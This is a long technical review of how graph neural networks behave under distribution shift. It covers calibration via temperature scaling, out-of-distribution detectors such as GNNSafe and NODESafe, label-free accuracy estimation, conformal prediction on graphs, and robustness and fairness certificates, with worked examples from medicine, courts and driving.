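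Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct a badly calibrated network. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, chosen on labelled data. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 2.2, a temperature of 2 halves the gap to 1.1 and lowers the confidence from 90% to 75%. The same class still comes first, so accuracy doesn't change. But a temperature chosen on one graph may be wrong for another.

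Bahi works out how wrong it becomes in the simple model where a network averages its neighbours' numbers. If the averages in the two classes have means m and −m and variance v, an average of g is evidence for class +1 worth a logit gap of 2mg/v. A network calibrated on the training graph keeps using that graph's m and v. The true gap on the new graph is κ times the network's gap, where

κ = (m_new / v_new) / (m_old / v_old)

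and the actual accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^(−κt)). Bahi calls κ the calibration slope. Below 1 the network is overconfident, above 1 it is underconfident, and the ideal temperature is 1/κ.

In the earlier example, at a homophily of 0.8, the mean was 0.6 and the variance 0.164. At a homophily of 0.55, they were 0.1 and 0.199, so κ is (0.1 / 0.199) / (0.6 / 0.164), or about 0.14. The model still assigns 90% confidence to its prediction for a node whose neighbours average 0.3, but such predictions are now right only 57% of the time.

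| Homophily of the new graph | κ | Accuracy when confidence is 90% | Ideal temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 97% | 0.6 |
| 0.8 (as in training) | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.14 | 57% | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −0.59 | 21% | None |

At a homophily of 0.3, the slope is negative because a larger average is stronger evidence for the wrong class. The network's most confident predictions are its least accurate, and temperature scaling cannot correct this with any positive temperature. A GCN also uses the node's own number, and at a homophily of 0.55, its predictions made with 90% confidence would be correct 63% of the time.

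Bahi's main theorem expresses κ in terms of homophily and the ratio r²/σ², and gives the same 0.14. According to the theorem, κ also doesn't depend on the number of neighbours, but this holds only if that number is the same in both graphs. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours, so going from ten neighbours to five doubles the variance and halves κ. Predictions made with 90% confidence are then correct 75% of the time, even if homophily hasn't changed.

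Noisier features have a similar effect. Doubling the noise variance at a homophily of 0.8 gives a κ of 0.62, and accuracy on predictions made with 90% confidence falls to 80%. Bahi proves that added noise makes the network overconfident, but concludes that every covariate shift does. Reducing noise, for example with a cleaner scanner, is also a covariate shift, and it would make the network underconfident.

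In simulations, the formula predicted the best temperature with an average error of 0.11, so it describes the simple model well. Finding the best temperature for a real graph without labels is harder.

### Choosing a temperature without labels

Bahi's method, STAC, estimates the network's accuracy on the new graph and picks the temperature that makes average confidence equal to that estimate. It makes two estimates of accuracy and uses the lower one. The first is the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on the old graph. The second is how often predictions agree after small random changes to the features and edges.

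STAC worked fairly well on synthetic graphs. With noisier features, it cut the calibration error from 0.203 to 0.100, while the best single temperature, chosen with the true labels, cut it to 0.024. Bahi then added noise to the features of five real graphs.

| Graph | No correction | Temperature from the old graph | STAC | Best temperature, using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
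| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

STAC made calibration worse on all five graphs. On amazon-ratings it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true figure was 38%. Bahi attributes the failure to the accuracy estimate, which seems right, since a single well-chosen temperature worked on every graph. Bahi's argument that a temperature from the old graph fails under shift is less convincing, because that temperature reduced the calibration error on four of the five graphs and beat STAC on the same four.

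Bahi also suggests estimating homophily without labels and putting the estimate into the formula for κ. This is easy in the simple model, where the product of two linked nodes' numbers averages (2h − 1)r². In the example, that average would fall from 0.6 to 0.1, and anyone with the unlabelled graph could see the change. On a real graph, the features might shift at the same time, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

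With two classes, applying one temperature to the whole graph keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, so even a perfect temperature can't identify which patients are unusual. Identifying them requires a score for each patient.

### Energy scores that spread between neighbours

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, take such a score from the logits of an ordinary GNN. Their method, GNNSafe, computes the energy of each node:

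energy = −log(sum of e^logit over all classes)

Large logits give low energy, which GNNSafe uses as a sign that an input is familiar. For example, logits of 4 and 1 give an energy of −4.05, and logits of 1 and −2 give −1.05. Confidence is 95% in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 3, while energy also depends on how large they are.

GNNSafe then spreads the scores along the edges, on the assumption that linked nodes tend to come from similar distributions. It replaces each node's energy with the midpoint between its own energy and its neighbours' average, and does this twice. If a whole region of a graph is unfamiliar, spreading raises the energy of nodes that scored low by chance. But it can also hide a single unusual node. A patient with an energy of −1 among familiar patients at −4 moves to −2.5 after one round and to about −3.25 after two.

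*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding the same number to every logit changes the energy score but not the predicted probabilities, so nothing in ordinary training keeps energies at a consistent level. A few nodes with extreme energies can then distort their neighbours' scores. The paper's method, NODESafe, adds two training penalties that keep the size and the sum of the logits similar across nodes.

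The table shows the share of shifted nodes that each method missed when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar nodes. Random guessing would miss 95%.

| Shift | Ordinary confidence | Energy alone | GNNSafe | NODESafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, some classes absent from training | 35% | 41% | 31% | 29% |
| Cora, artificially mixed features | 65% | 66% | 39% | 23% |
| Cora, randomly generated edges | 87% | 89% | 73% | 26% |
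| Twitch users in other regions | 97% | 92% | 76% | 47% |
| arXiv papers from after 2017 | 91% | 91% | 87% | 84% |

GNNSafe's results are much weaker on Twitch and arXiv, where the shifts come from real differences between regions and years. Its results on Twitch also vary widely around the average. It missed 44% of users in the Russian network and 94% in the Spanish one, where it did practically no better than guessing. On arXiv, it detected 13% of the later papers while wrongly flagging 5% of the earlier ones.

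Spreading may help less on arXiv because later papers cite earlier ones, so familiar and unfamiliar nodes are neighbours. In the Twitch tests, the unfamiliar nodes make up whole separate graphs, which suits the method. Yang and colleagues offer two other explanations for their small improvement on arXiv: the scores of old and new papers are close together, and the network isn't very accurate to begin with.

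Detection improves if training includes examples of unfamiliar data. When its training included users from an English-speaking network, NODESafe missed only 3% of the users in the other Twitch networks. With arXiv papers from 2015 and 2016 as examples, the same approach still missed 75% of the later papers. A hospital could use scans from a second hospital in this way, but the benefit might not extend to a third hospital whose scans differ in other ways.

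### Confidence that falls with distance

A network can be very confident about an input far from its training data because its confidence depends only on the input's distance from the boundary between classes. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks for Drug Discovery Under Distributional Shift* (Han, Lakshminarayanan and Liu, 2021) introduces GNN-SNGP, a GNN that also takes into account the input's distance from the training data.

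The model differs from an ordinary GNN in two main ways. First, it limits the message-passing weights and adds a connection that carries each node's old representation forward, which together help keep the representations of different molecules apart. Second, its final layer is an approximate Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a variance as well as a logit. The variance grows as the input moves away from the training data. A standard approximation then divides the logit by √(1 + (π/8) × variance), which works like a separate temperature for each molecule. A confidence of 90% stays at 90% when the variance is near zero, but falls to 78% at a variance of 5 and to 68% at a variance of 20.

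Han and colleagues tested it on CardioTox, their dataset of more than 9,000 drug-like molecules. The task is to predict whether a molecule blocks hERG, a protein that helps control the heart's rhythm. One test set came from the same source as the training data. The other two came from different databases, and more than 80% of their molecules were structurally distant from the training molecules.

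| Test set | ROC-AUC, ordinary GNN | ROC-AUC, GNN-SNGP | Calibration error, ordinary GNN | Calibration error, GNN-SNGP | Calibration error, ensemble of GNN-SNGPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.919 | 0.932 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| Second database (NCATS) | 0.786 | 0.836 | 0.102 | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| Third database (FDA) | 0.831 | 0.885 | 0.082 | 0.044 | 0.021 |

GNN-SNGP was both better calibrated and more accurate on all three sets. But its calibration error still rose under shift, and an ensemble of such networks reduced the error more than GNN-SNGP alone. It was also limited in how well it distinguished molecules close to the training data from those far away. Given one of each, it assigned higher confidence to the close one 68% of the time in the FDA set, compared with 63% for the ordinary GNN.

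The most dangerous mistake in this task is to call a toxic molecule safe with high confidence. In each of the shifted sets, 1.7% of the molecules to which the ordinary GNN gave less than a 10% chance of toxicity were toxic. GNN-SNGP reduced this to 1.3% and 1.0%. According to the paper's text, the ensemble eliminated these errors in the FDA set, but the paper's table lists a rate of 1.1%. This error rate was higher in the familiar set, at 4.1% for the ordinary GNN, perhaps because the sets contain different shares of toxic molecules. The rate therefore can't be used to measure how far the data have shifted.

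*Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses a method called G-ΔUQ, which represents each input by its difference from a randomly chosen anchor, paired with the anchor itself. If the input is 3, an anchor of 1 gives the pair (2, 1), and an anchor of 4 gives (−1, 4). Both pairs contain the same information, and training teaches the network to give the same answer for either. The answers may differ for an unfamiliar input, and the size of the disagreement measures the network's uncertainty.

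Subtracting one graph from another can produce edges with a weight of −1, so an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, subtracts node features or the network's internal representations instead. The internal representations have the advantage of also reflecting the edges. Bahi reports that G-ΔUQ improves calibration under covariate, concept and size shifts compared with ordinary temperature scaling, but it requires retraining the network, so a hospital couldn't simply add it to a model it had bought.

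### Spotting unfamiliar traffic

A car can immediately check predictions about the last few seconds, a source of feedback that a single brain scan lacks. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) use this feedback to detect unfamiliar traffic in *Forecasting the Past*. They keep the trained forecasting model unchanged and add a second output network, which learns to predict the later half of a vehicle's observed path from the earlier half.

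The warning score comes from the gradient of that prediction's loss, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit what the vehicle did. If the forecast is a normal distribution, the gradient with respect to the mean is the error divided by the variance, so a confident mistake raises the score much more than an uncertain one. An error of one metre gives a gradient of 4 if the standard deviation was half a metre, but only 0.25 if it was two metres.

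On a dataset with new cities and new kinds of weather, the gradient had an AUC of 0.71 for telling unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. The best earlier method scored 0.57. Using the loss instead gave 0.51, no better than guessing.

De Vita and colleagues retrained HiVT, a graph-based transformer, on data that left out certain manoeuvres. The AUC was 0.71 for right turns, 0.70 for left turns and 0.79 for high speeds. However, the unfamiliar manoeuvres often scored lower than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method predicts, and results varied more between runs. The team suspects that training didn't converge properly after so much data was removed. If unfamiliar cases can score either higher or lower than familiar ones, the detector is hard to use, because an operator has to decide in advance which scores should trigger an alarm.

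The best results came from a simple driving simulator, where the team scored each scene one second before a crash. The AUC for telling crashes from safe driving was between 0.96 and 0.999 across three kinds of road layout. A standard method did equally well on merging traffic, the easiest layout. These crashes are also a more extreme shift than a new city or a rainy day.

An AUC of 0.71 can look more useful than it is. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow normal curves of the same width, a threshold that falsely flags 5% of familiar scenes would catch about 19% of unfamiliar ones. With an AUC of 0.96, it would catch about 80%.

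### Testing a whole batch at once

A detector that is weak on single cases can still reveal that a hospital's data as a whole have shifted. GNNSafe flagged 5% of papers like those it was trained on and 13% of later papers. If it had the same rates on brain scans, it would flag about five of 100 scans from the training distribution and about 13 of 100 shifted scans. That difference is 3.7 standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. With only 11 scans, the expected numbers are 0.6 and 1.4, too close for the hospital to tell whether its data have shifted.

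A more general test compares a set of old graphs with a set of new ones. One measure, maximum mean discrepancy, adds up the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the similarities are 0.8 within the old set, 0.7 within the new one and 0.6 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.2 = 0.3. To check whether 0.3 is unusual, one can pool all the graphs, split them at random into sets of the original sizes and recalculate the measure, perhaps 1,000 times. If only five random splits reach 0.3, a shift is very likely.

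This procedure assumes that the graphs are independent, which is reasonable for scans of different patients. It doesn't suit nodes in one network, which influence one another. A positive result shows only that the data differ. With thousands of scans, the test would pick up a change in the scanner that had no effect on the diagnoses.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital most wants to know how accurate the model is on its own patients. *GNNEvaluator* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a second GNN to estimate this. The method makes several hundred altered copies of part of the training graph by deleting edges, hiding features, mixing nodes or taking smaller pieces. These copies keep their original labels, so the first GNN's accuracy can be measured on each one. The second GNN learns to predict that accuracy from how similar the copy's node representations are to those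 of the training graph. It can then estimate the first GNN's accuracy on a graph without labels.

The team tested the method on six transfers between three citation networks, using four types of GNN and an MLP. The estimate's average error ranged from 6.8 to 16.4 percentage points across the transfers. This was usually lower than the error of methods borrowed from image recognition, though the lead is sometimes smaller than it appears. For one transfer, the paper gives a rival method's average error as 24.6 points, but the five errors it lists for that method average 15.5, compared with 10.7 for GNNEvaluator.

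An average error of around 11 points is large enough that a hospital with an estimate of 80% couldn't tell whether the true accuracy was 70% or 90%. If the true accuracy is 80%, labelling nine random cases gives about the same average error, and labelling 100 reduces it to about 3 points. Estimating accuracy without labels therefore makes sense mainly where labels are very slow or expensive to get, as they are for aneurysms that may rupture years later.

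A hospital that buys a model may not have access to the graph it was trained on. *Online GNN Evaluation Under Test-Time Graph Distribution Shifts* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this situation, called LeBeD. To compute it, the hospital trains a fresh copy of the network on the new graph, treating the original model's predictions as correct labels, and measures the distance between the two networks' weights. The idea is that training on a graph similar to the original should lead to similar weights.

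LeBeD produces a score that should be higher when a model makes more errors, so it can rank models but not estimate their accuracy. The score's average rank correlation with the true error ranged from 0.52 to 0.78 across six datasets. Simpler scores based on confidence were less consistent, and some rose with error on some datasets but fell with it on others. A ranking could help a company decide which of 50 hospitals to inspect first, but a single hospital could learn little from it about whether its own model is good enough.

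More recent work hasn't solved the problem. STAC, from 2026, relies on estimates of this kind, and its 43-point error on amazon-ratings is larger than any average error reported for GNNEvaluator.

### Handing difficult cases to a person

Developers often propose that the model should handle familiar cases and pass the rest to a human expert. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are shifted. The model is wrong on 10% of the familiar cases and 40% of the shifted ones, which makes 90 + 40 = 130 errors. If N is the number of cases, p the shifted share, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the reviewer's load is

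N × [p × D + (1 − p) × F]

and the number of errors missed among the shifted cases is

N × p × (1 − D) × (error rate on shifted cases).

The second formula assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the detector is equally likely to flag the model's correct and incorrect predictions. The table uses the detection rates from the arXiv and Twitch tests, plus a hypothetical rate of 95%. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

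| Detector | Cases to review | Shifted cases among them | Errors missed among shifted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe, as on later papers (13% detected) | 58 | 13 | 35 of 40 |
| NODESafe, as on other Twitch networks (53% detected) | 98 | 53 | 19 of 40 |
| Imaginary detector (95% detected) | 140 | 95 | 2 of 40 |

With the first detector, the reviewer corrects about ten errors, five from shifted cases and between four and five from false alarms. The reviewer would have found seven or eight by checking 58 cases chosen at random. The detector is therefore hardly better than random selection, even though its detection rate is more than double its false-alarm rate.

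Lowering the threshold catches more shifted cases but can overload the reviewer. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUC of 0.71 would have to flag about 52% of familiar cases to catch 80% of the shifted ones, so the reviewer would see about 550 of the 1,000 cases. If shifts are rare, most alarms are false even with a strict threshold. With only ten shifted cases in 1,000, the first detector would raise about 51 alarms, of which one or two would be real. A busy doctor might start to ignore them.

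Even a perfect detector of shift would miss the 90 errors on familiar cases. Handing over low-confidence cases could catch some of them, but this depends on calibration. In the homophily example, a rule that accepts predictions with at least 80% confidence would accept 87% of cases from the training distribution, and 97% of those predictions would be right. After homophily falls to 0.55, the same rule would still accept 68% of cases, but only 62% of those predictions would be right.

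A driverless car may have nobody to take over. The simulator test gave one second of warning, too little for a passenger or remote operator to understand the scene and take control. The car would have to respond by itself, for example by slowing down, so frequent false alarms would make it brake often.

### When every input looks familiar

All the detectors for nodes, molecules and batches described above compute their scores from the input graph. A pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of those scores, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag 5% of new cases, however many predictions have become wrong.

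When the court system from the first section starts its support programme, for example, the defendants' energy scores stay low, their data is no further from the training data than before, and the model's predictions still agree across anchors. GNNEvaluator would also give the same accuracy estimate as before. Both papers on estimating accuracy state that they assume covariate shift.

The fall in homophily at the start of this section is a less extreme case, because it also makes linked nodes less alike, which is visible without labels. Many real shifts probably leave some trace of this kind, but whether a detector picks it up depends on what the detector measures. In tests by Bazhenov and colleagues, for example, ordinary uncertainty hardly responded to a change in how tightly neighbours were linked.

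Only outcomes can reveal a pure concept shift, so a model's users have to compare its predictions with outcomes for a random sample of the cases that the detector passed as familiar. In driving, this can be done within seconds because the other car's real path soon becomes known, and the detector by De Vita and colleagues already uses part of that information. A hospital may have to wait years. A court never sees the outcome for the defendants it detains, so it could find that its model underestimates risk but might never learn that the model has begun to overestimate risk.

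## What can be guaranteed about a graph model's predictions?

The detectors in the last section can fail without warning, but two kinds of method come with mathematical proofs. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A robustness certificate proves that changing only a few edges or features can't change a prediction. Moving a model to a new hospital or city usually breaks the assumptions behind both. In the earlier homophily example, label sets designed to contain the true label for 95% of nodes would do so for only 65% after the shift. A hospital can restore the conformal guarantee with about 100 labelled cases of its own, though the label sets may become too large to be useful.

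### From a score to a set of labels

Conformal prediction works with any trained classifier. It needs a calibration set of labeled nodes that were not used in training. Suppose a hospital has 99 such nodes and accepts an error rate of 10%.

1. It gives each calibration node a score that is higher when the model's prediction fits the true label less well. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
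2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new node, it scores every possible label and keeps those that score no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for three diseases, the set contains the first two. For a patient with 96%, 3% and 1%, it contains only the first.

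The threshold is the 90th score because the new node's true label also has a score, which makes 100 in total. If the new node is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. With n calibration nodes and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

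The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated. A poor model still reaches 90% coverage, but with larger sets. If there are only two possible labels, a doctor learns nothing from a set that contains both.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With one particular set of 99 independent cases, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%.

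### When nodes count as interchangeable

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test cases wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable, but this is less obvious for nodes in a graph, since they influence one another through their edges.

*Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduced the CF-GNN method and set out conditions under which the guarantee holds on a graph. In *GRAPHLCP*, Baghershahi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how these conditions apply to a node-level task. The whole graph must be available from the start, the split into training, calibration and test nodes must be random, and training can't use the calibration or test labels. An ordinary GNN doesn't use the order of the nodes, so swapping a calibration node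 with a test node only swaps their scores.

These are the conditions of a transductive test with a random split, which rarely resembles deployment. If a patient joins a population graph after calibration, their arrival can change the graph around them, and the proof no longer applies. When each patient's brain is a separate graph, it is enough for the calibration patients and new patients to come from the same population, but patients from a different hospital generally don't.

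### How far coverage can fall

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), by Barber, Candès and colleagues, limits how much coverage a shift can cost. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, apply the result to graphs that change over time:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (Σ wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 for calibration case i. The term dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole list of scores before and after case i and the new case swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds.

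Suppose 49 of a hospital's 99 calibration patients are recent, each with a distance of 0.05, and the other 50 date from before the hospital changed scanners, each with a distance of 0.25. With equal weights, the last term is (49 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.25) / 100, or about 0.15, so guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 75%. Reducing the earlier patients' weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers the term to 3.7 / 55, or about 0.07, and raises guaranteed coverage to 83%. The threshold then depends mostly on the 49 recent patients, which makes it less stable.

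The hospital can't calculate these distances, though, because they depend on the true labels of new patients. It has to choose the weights based on what it knows about the shift, for example by favouring recent cases.

The formula gives a minimum for coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a simpler version, in which coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. In the homophily example, that distance is 0.44 between the score distributions at homophily 0.8 and 0.55, so a threshold set for 95% coverage would guarantee only 51%. Actual coverage would be 65% at homophily 0.55 and 22% at 0.3.

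### Keeping coverage as the data change

Some newer methods are designed to keep coverage near its target when the data shift. They differ mainly in the information they require about the new data.

Wang and colleagues' method, NCPNET, learns the weights from labelled calibration data to keep its prediction sets small. It also mixes each node's score with the scores of nodes close to it in the graph or in time.

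*Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs* (Xu, Lu and Giannakis, 2026) presents GLocalCP, a method for graphs that grow as new nodes arrive. It adjusts a threshold after every prediction, once the true label is known. With a step size of 0.01 and a target error rate of 10%, the threshold rises by 0.009 after a miss, when the prediction set leaves out the true label, and falls by 0.001 after a success. These changes cancel out when one prediction in ten is a miss. The method also uses a local threshold, which it corrects most strongly for nodes whose representations are similar to that of the node just predicted.

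Correia and Louizos need only unlabelled data from the new setting. The model gives every possible label a score, so the true label's score, though unknown, must lie between the lowest and the highest. From these two scores they derive an upper limit on the loss of coverage, averaged over all possible coverage targets, and choose calibration weights that make this limit as low as possible. They tested the method on photographs and synthetic data, but not on graphs.

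| Method | Test data | Target | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCPNET | Wikipedia and Reddit activity over time | 95% | 95–99% | 1.07–1.31 |
| GLocalCP | Nodes joining seven graphs | 90% | 90% | 1.2–10.6 |
| Unlabelled weighting | Photographs from wildlife cameras | 90% | 88% (80% without it) | 46 (24 without it) |
| Unlabelled weighting | Severely corrupted photographs | 90% | 84% (30% without it) | 266 (3 without it) |

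NCPNET's results look good, though the task was fairly easy. Two of the three networks it used on the Wikipedia data were about 96% accurate, so always giving only the most likely label would have met the 95% target with smaller sets. The method helped more with the third network, which was 90% accurate.

The comparison with ordinary conformal prediction also looks unreliable. On the Wikipedia data, one standard method reportedly had 68% coverage with an average of 1.68 labels per set. No method averages more than two labels per set on these data, so there are presumably only two possible labels. At least 68% of the sets must then contain both labels, and therefore the correct one. Coverage could be as low as 68% only if every single-label set were wrong, yet the network was 96% accurate. A mistake in the code or the reporting seems more likely than a failure of the method.

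NCPNET's coverage also depends on the settings that control how it mixes scores. Wang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these settings on a co-authorship graph. Only the combination they adopted reached 95% coverage, though the others were all above 93%.

The proof for GLocalCP doesn't assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. However the graph changes, the share of prediction sets that miss the true label must approach 10% over a long enough run. In the same tests, two earlier methods designed for fixed graphs produced sets that included the true label for only 73% to 88% of nodes. Much of that shortfall probably came from the graphs' growth rather than from a change in the kind of node, because nodes arrived in random order in six of the seven graphs. The seventh, the arXiv citation network, added papers in order of publication year.

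Because GLocalCP needs the true label after every prediction, it suits driving better than medicine or the courts, where outcomes can come years later or never. A guarantee about the long-run average error rate also allows too many errors for a month at a new hospital, as long as later predictions bring the average back down.

When the model itself no longer works, restoring coverage can require very large prediction sets. On the severely corrupted photographs, even the best possible threshold, chosen with the true labels, produced sets averaging 339 of the 1,000 labels. The method also worked best with a variant that its proof doesn't fully apply to. The variant with proven limits reached 85% coverage on the wildlife photographs and 75% on the corrupted ones. When there is little or no shift, the weights can make coverage worse, so Correia and Louizos recommend checking for a shift first.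 Because the weights depend only on unlabelled inputs, they can't correct for a pure concept shift.

### Coverage for one patient group or one kind of road

Average coverage of 90% can hide much lower coverage for some cases. If a method covers 95% of adults but only 70% of children, and one patient in five is a child, its overall coverage is 90%. Similarly, a driving model could cover 94% of scenes on straight roads and 54% on bends, and still average 90% if one scene in ten has a bend.

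No method can guarantee useful 90% coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions, so researchers aim for good coverage within groups of similar cases. On graphs, this matters most for nodes whose neighbours belong to other classes. Baghershahi and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction falls well short of its target coverage on these nodes, though it covers nodes with similar neighbours well.

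The GRAPHLCP method gives more weight to calibration nodes that are close to the new node in the graph. It first adds links between nodes with similar representations, then measures closeness by where a random walk from a node tends to end up. To find badly covered groups, the researchers searched along 100 random directions in the data for the slice of nodes with the lowest coverage.

| Dataset | Average coverage, ordinary → GRAPHLCP | Worst slice, ordinary → GRAPHLCP | Average set size, ordinary → GRAPHLCP |
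|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed papers (3 labels) | 90% → 90% | 71% → 80% | 1.09 → 1.82 labels |
| Amazon computer products (10 labels) | 90% → 90% | 72% → 80% | 1.08 → 4.33 labels |
| US election results (a number) | 90% → 90% | 49% → 68% | Interval 2% longer |

Across all 13 datasets, worst-slice coverage rose from 49–75% to 63–81%. Even a method with perfectly uniform coverage would score below 90% on this measure, because the search picks out slices that did badly by chance. The prediction sets barely grew for the election data, but became four times as large for the Amazon products, which might make them useless in practice.

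GRAPHLCP's guarantee of average coverage assumes a random split of one graph, so it doesn't extend to distribution shift. The paper doesn't prove that coverage holds within groups, and none of the groups it tested was a patient group or a type of road.

A hospital that knows which groups matter can calibrate each one separately. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, as long as its new cases are exchangeable with its calibration cases. Each group needs at least nine labelled cases. With fewer, the threshold's position would be past the end of the sorted list of scores, so the prediction set has to include every label. With the 11 participants at the smallest ABIDE site, the threshold would be the highest of the 11 scores, and a single unusual patient could make every set much larger.

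### Proving that a prediction can't change

Conformal prediction deals with how often a set of predicted answers contains the right one. A robustness certificate proves that a particular prediction on a given graph will stay the same under any change to the graph within a stated limit.

In the first section's example of four brain regions, suppose a network calls region A abnormal if its value after one layer is above 1.8. A's value is 2.5. Deleting the edge from A to B raises it to 3, and deleting the edge from A to C lowers it to 2. No other single deletion affects A, so the prediction is certified against the loss of any one edge. It isn't certified against the loss of two, because deleting both of A's edges lowers its value to 0.5.

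Checking every case quickly becomes impractical, because there are about 500,000 ways to delete one or two edges from a graph with 1,000 edges. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a program that avoids checking each case separately. The user specifies which edges may change, the maximum number of changes in total and per node, and a range for each feature. GNNev turns the neural network and these limits into equations and inequalities, and adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

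A solver then looks for a solution, which would be a change that alters the prediction. If there is none, the prediction is certified. GNNev saves time by starting with only the network's last layer and loose limits on the values that enter it. If even this simplified problem has no solution, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and tries again.

Liu and colleagues tested GNNev on networks with three message-passing layers, allowing 300 seconds per prediction on a single processor core. When each node summed its neighbours' messages and up to two edges could be deleted, GNNev settled every case within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer, two graphs of roughly 3,000 papers each. These problems stay small because only edges within three steps of a node can affect its prediction.

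Graph-level predictions were harder to certify, because every node contributes to them. The test graphs were molecules and proteins, typically with a few dozen nodes or fewer, whereas each brain graph in the autism benchmark has 116 nodes and about 1,500 edges. A delay of a few minutes to compute a certificate could be acceptable in a hospital but not in a self-driving car.

Verification can also reveal weaknesses. One test involved detecting fraud in a graph of Amazon reviewers. With a network that averages messages from neighbouring nodes, changing the length of the username to between one and ten characters was enough to alter the prediction for 29% of the nodes tested. Networks of this type were generally more vulnerable than those that use sums or maxima. In most cases, changing a few edges was enough to alter a prediction.

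A certificate shows that small changes to the graph won't change a prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is correct, so even a patient's misdiagnosis can be certified.

### Certifying fairness

*Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* applies the idea to a whole group of predictions. Its method, ELEGANT, aims to keep the parity gap between two demographic groups below a chosen limit, even if an attacker alters the records or links of certain vulnerable people.

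ELEGANT relies on randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to the vulnerable people's features many times and records how often the gap stays below the limit. If this happens with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the majority result can't change unless the total change in features is larger than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the second section. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this radius is 0.64. A similar calculation with randomly flipped links gives the number of links that an attacker can change. Because ELEGANT estimates p from a finite number of samples, its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

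On the Bail graph, ELEGANT certified between 89.5% and 96.0% of randomly drawn test groups, depending on the network.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary → ELEGANT | Parity gap in points, ordinary → ELEGANT | Test groups certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 89.8% → 89.9% | 9.4 → 6.4 | 94.3% |
| GCN | 90.5% → 89.6% | 10.1 → 9.6 | 96.0% |
| Jumping Knowledge network | 91.9% → 89.3% | 10.1 → 6.3 | 89.5% |

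The gaps are smaller partly because ELEGANT chooses the fairest of its many noisy sets of predictions. The gaps are also uncertain, with a spread of about three points.

The meaning of a certificate depends on the limit set for the fairness gap. The paper's attack experiments on a German credit dataset used a limit 50% above an ordinary GCN's gap, so a certified model could be less fair than an unattacked ordinary one. In the same experiments, the certificates covered up to four changed links but not eight.

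The Bail graph is a poor fit for such small limits, because correcting one person's record could change dozens of its calculated links.

### What a new hospital or city would require

Robustness and fairness certificates were designed to protect against attackers, who try to change as little as possible to avoid notice, but at a new hospital nearly all the data may differ slightly. In the four-region example, if the new hospital's scanner measured every region 1 lower, A's value would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 and the prediction would change, even with every edge still in place. Different software could also add or remove hundreds of edges in a brain graph, while the experiments with GNNev and ELEGANT mostly involve changes to a handful of edges.

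Raising the limits wouldn't solve this. GNNev's running time grows quickly with the number of edges that may change, and very wide limits include changes that no hospital would cause. Suppose a network's output depends on the difference between two regions' activity. A scanner that raises both by 0.5 doesn't change the output. But a certificate that lets each region's activity vary by 0.5 separately has to allow for a change of 1 in the difference, so it may fail unnecessarily.

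A certificate for natural shift would need limits that describe how scanners or maps actually differ, such as one unknown offset shared by all regions. It would also need evidence that the new site falls within those limits, perhaps from scanning the same volunteers on the old and new machines. A fairness certificate would have to cover a different population, not just the original population with a few people's records altered.

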